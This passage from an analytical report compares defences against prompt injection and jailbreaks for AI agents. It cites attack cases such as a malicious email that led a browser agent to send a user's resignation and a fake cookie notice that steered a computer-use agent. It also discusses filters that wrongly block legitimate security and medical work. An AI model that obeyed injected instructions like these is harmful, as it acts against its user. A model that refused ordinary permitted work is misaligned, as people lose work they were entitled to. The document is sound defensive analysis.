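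Progent and ROPE seem to offer a better trade-off, but the tasks were fairly simple. On a more open-ended set, Progent cut the share of tasks completed from 47% to 7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43%. Four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

CaMeL loses tasks partly because the first model has to plan without seeing the data. It can't write a sensible program for "do everything on my to-do list" without seeing the list. Tasks also fail when the model writes code that doesn't run. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and with one model it had no working program in 68% of cases. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but on average the agents completed 25% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 59% without it. Their own system replaces the program with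 a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software checks each recipient and amount against the user's request. It stopped every attack and used less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL, but completed only 28% of ordinary tasks.

CaMeL is more useful but much less safe without its security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model. In another case, a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the first model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful.

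The design is even harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever the agent might see. This kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expected to click.

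How much usefulness is worth giving up for security depends on what the agent can do. *NOMOS* (2026) found that repeating the user's request to the agent cut attack success from 46.5% to 31.9% with almost no downside. That might be enough for an agent that only sorts restaurant reviews. The paper's own system, which checks every action against a written policy, kept every injection from reaching the attacker's goal but reduced usefulness by 8.3 percentage points. That looks like a good trade for an agent that can send money.

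OpenAI and Google rely more on continuous hardening. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker tests an injection in a simulator and uses the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, to improve the injection before using it. In one attack, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, although the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

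OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise say that nobody can list every possible attack. They found that training on attacks can make a model more resistant without noticeably harming its other abilities, but they want further defences at every layer of the system. This approach keeps the agent useful for open-ended tasks, which CaMeL handles badly, but it doesn't answer Willison's objection when actions are irreversible.

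OpenAI partly concedes this in its advice to users. It recommends keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, checking carefully before confirming a purchase or an email, and giving specific instructions. Results from Ma and colleagues support the last recommendation. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had spelled out the task, and 54% when the user had let the content the agent read determine what it did.

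### When attackers can use another model

A strong filter on one model prevents little misuse if a similar model is easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's search showed how much easier some leading models are to break than others, so attackers have a good reason to switch. If p₁ is an attacker's chance of success with the filtered model, p₂ the chance with the best alternative model, and p₀ the chance with no model at all, a perfect filter removes this share of the first model's uplift:

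(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 5% with help from the model the filter protects and 1% with no model. If the attacker can switch to another model that gives a 4% chance, a filter that nobody breaks still removes only a quarter of the uplift, but it removes nearly nine-tenths if the other model gives 1.5%. Adding a first decent filter to the model that is easiest to jailbreak may therefore prevent more misuse than patching the strongest filter again.

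Moving to a weaker model should hurt an attacker most in a long project, where small errors add up. AISI's tests suggest the same, since open-weight models lagged further behind on the long simulated network attack than on short tasks. The attacker may also have to split the work between models and check more of it.

A filter that only delays attackers mostly postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time to fix the flaws they would exploit. If open models reach a filtered model's level six months later, software companies have six months to find and fix the flaws that the filtered model can find, as Anthropic's partners were meant to do with Mythos 5. Attackers who then get an equally capable open model will have fewer flaws to exploit.

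Prompt injection is different because the victim chooses the model. Gray Swan found huge differences in how well models resist these attacks, so someone who switches to a more resistant agent is much safer. Attackers may respond by focusing on people with weaker agents. Total harm might then barely fall, but the filter would still be worth having for each person who uses it.

No one appears to have published measurements of how many people switch to another model after a filter blocks them, so we can only guess how much misuse a filter merely moves elsewhere.

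### When a filter makes people take bigger risks

A leaky filter can be worse than none if people trust it too much. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that some people who care about privacy post their photos only because they believe Fawkes protects them. Hönig and colleagues have the same worry about artists. Both arguments are plausible, but neither group measured whether people behaved this way.

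A developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it won't release any model that would add more than $1 million of expected harm a year. Its new model would add $10 million without a filter. Tests suggest that a filter removes 95% of the harm, leaving $500,000, so the developer releases the model. If the filter actually removes only 60%, the release adds $4 million of expected harm a year. Without the filter, the developer would not have released the model, so it would have added none of this harm.

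Errors of this size are realistic. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six safeguards separately, the results greatly underestimated how many attacks would get past all six together. An attack success rate of zero can also mislead. DRIFT, one of the defences in the table above, let no attacks through on four of the models Xu and colleagues tested, but mostly because those agents did so little, completing fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. A company that saw only that rate might give such an agent access to its payments and then replace the model with a more capable one.

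Safeguards influence what developers release, as Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 to the public but not Mythos 5 shows. That doesn't mean Anthropic trusted its filters too much. There seems to be no study of whether overconfidence in filters has led developers to release models they would otherwise have held back.

Removing the filter from a model already in use would be a poor remedy, because the risk would rise to the full $10 million. Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer can instead have outsiders attack the filter, and base the decision on a pessimistic estimate of how much harm the filter prevents.

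### When a filter blocks the people it should help

False positives can also make a filter do more harm than good. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who want to misuse a model, a filter that took 20 hours to break prevented either $9.9 million or $500,000 of expected harm a year, depending on how dangerous the ten most persistent people were. Suppose the service also handles 100 million harmless requests a year, and the filter blocks 0.05% of them. If each of these 50,000 blocks wastes $15 of somebody's time, they cost $750,000 a year. The filter is clearly worthwhile in the first case and worse than none in the second, even though it takes just as long to break and blocks the same share of harmless requests in both.

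If the average loss is $15, some users could still lose much more. Most people whose cooking question gets blocked will just ask again, but a security engineer trying to understand an attack in progress, or a biologist working on a vaccine, may lose hours. The engineer and the biologist are also more likely to be blocked, because their questions resemble dangerous ones.

Defenders may lose more from a leaky filter than attackers do. A determined attacker will spend 20 hours looking for a way past it, while a bank engineer whose request is blocked probably won't try to jailbreak a model at work and risk losing the account. If this happens often, the filter takes a useful tool away from defenders while the most persistent attackers can still use it.

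The published evidence shows that such blocks happen but not how much damage they do. Anthropic's reports on Fable 5, for instance, don't show how many blocked users were defenders or scientists, or what they did next. There appear to be no published measurements of how much security work or medical research such blocks have delayed.

Developers can reduce the burden without letting everyone through. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a weaker model answer some blocked requests, which is enough for many routine questions but not for work that needs the stronger model. Developers can also check who someone is and relax the filter for that person. This helps most with questions that an engineer and a thief would word identically. But checking takes time, and an independent researcher or a small hospital may find it harder to qualify than a large company would.
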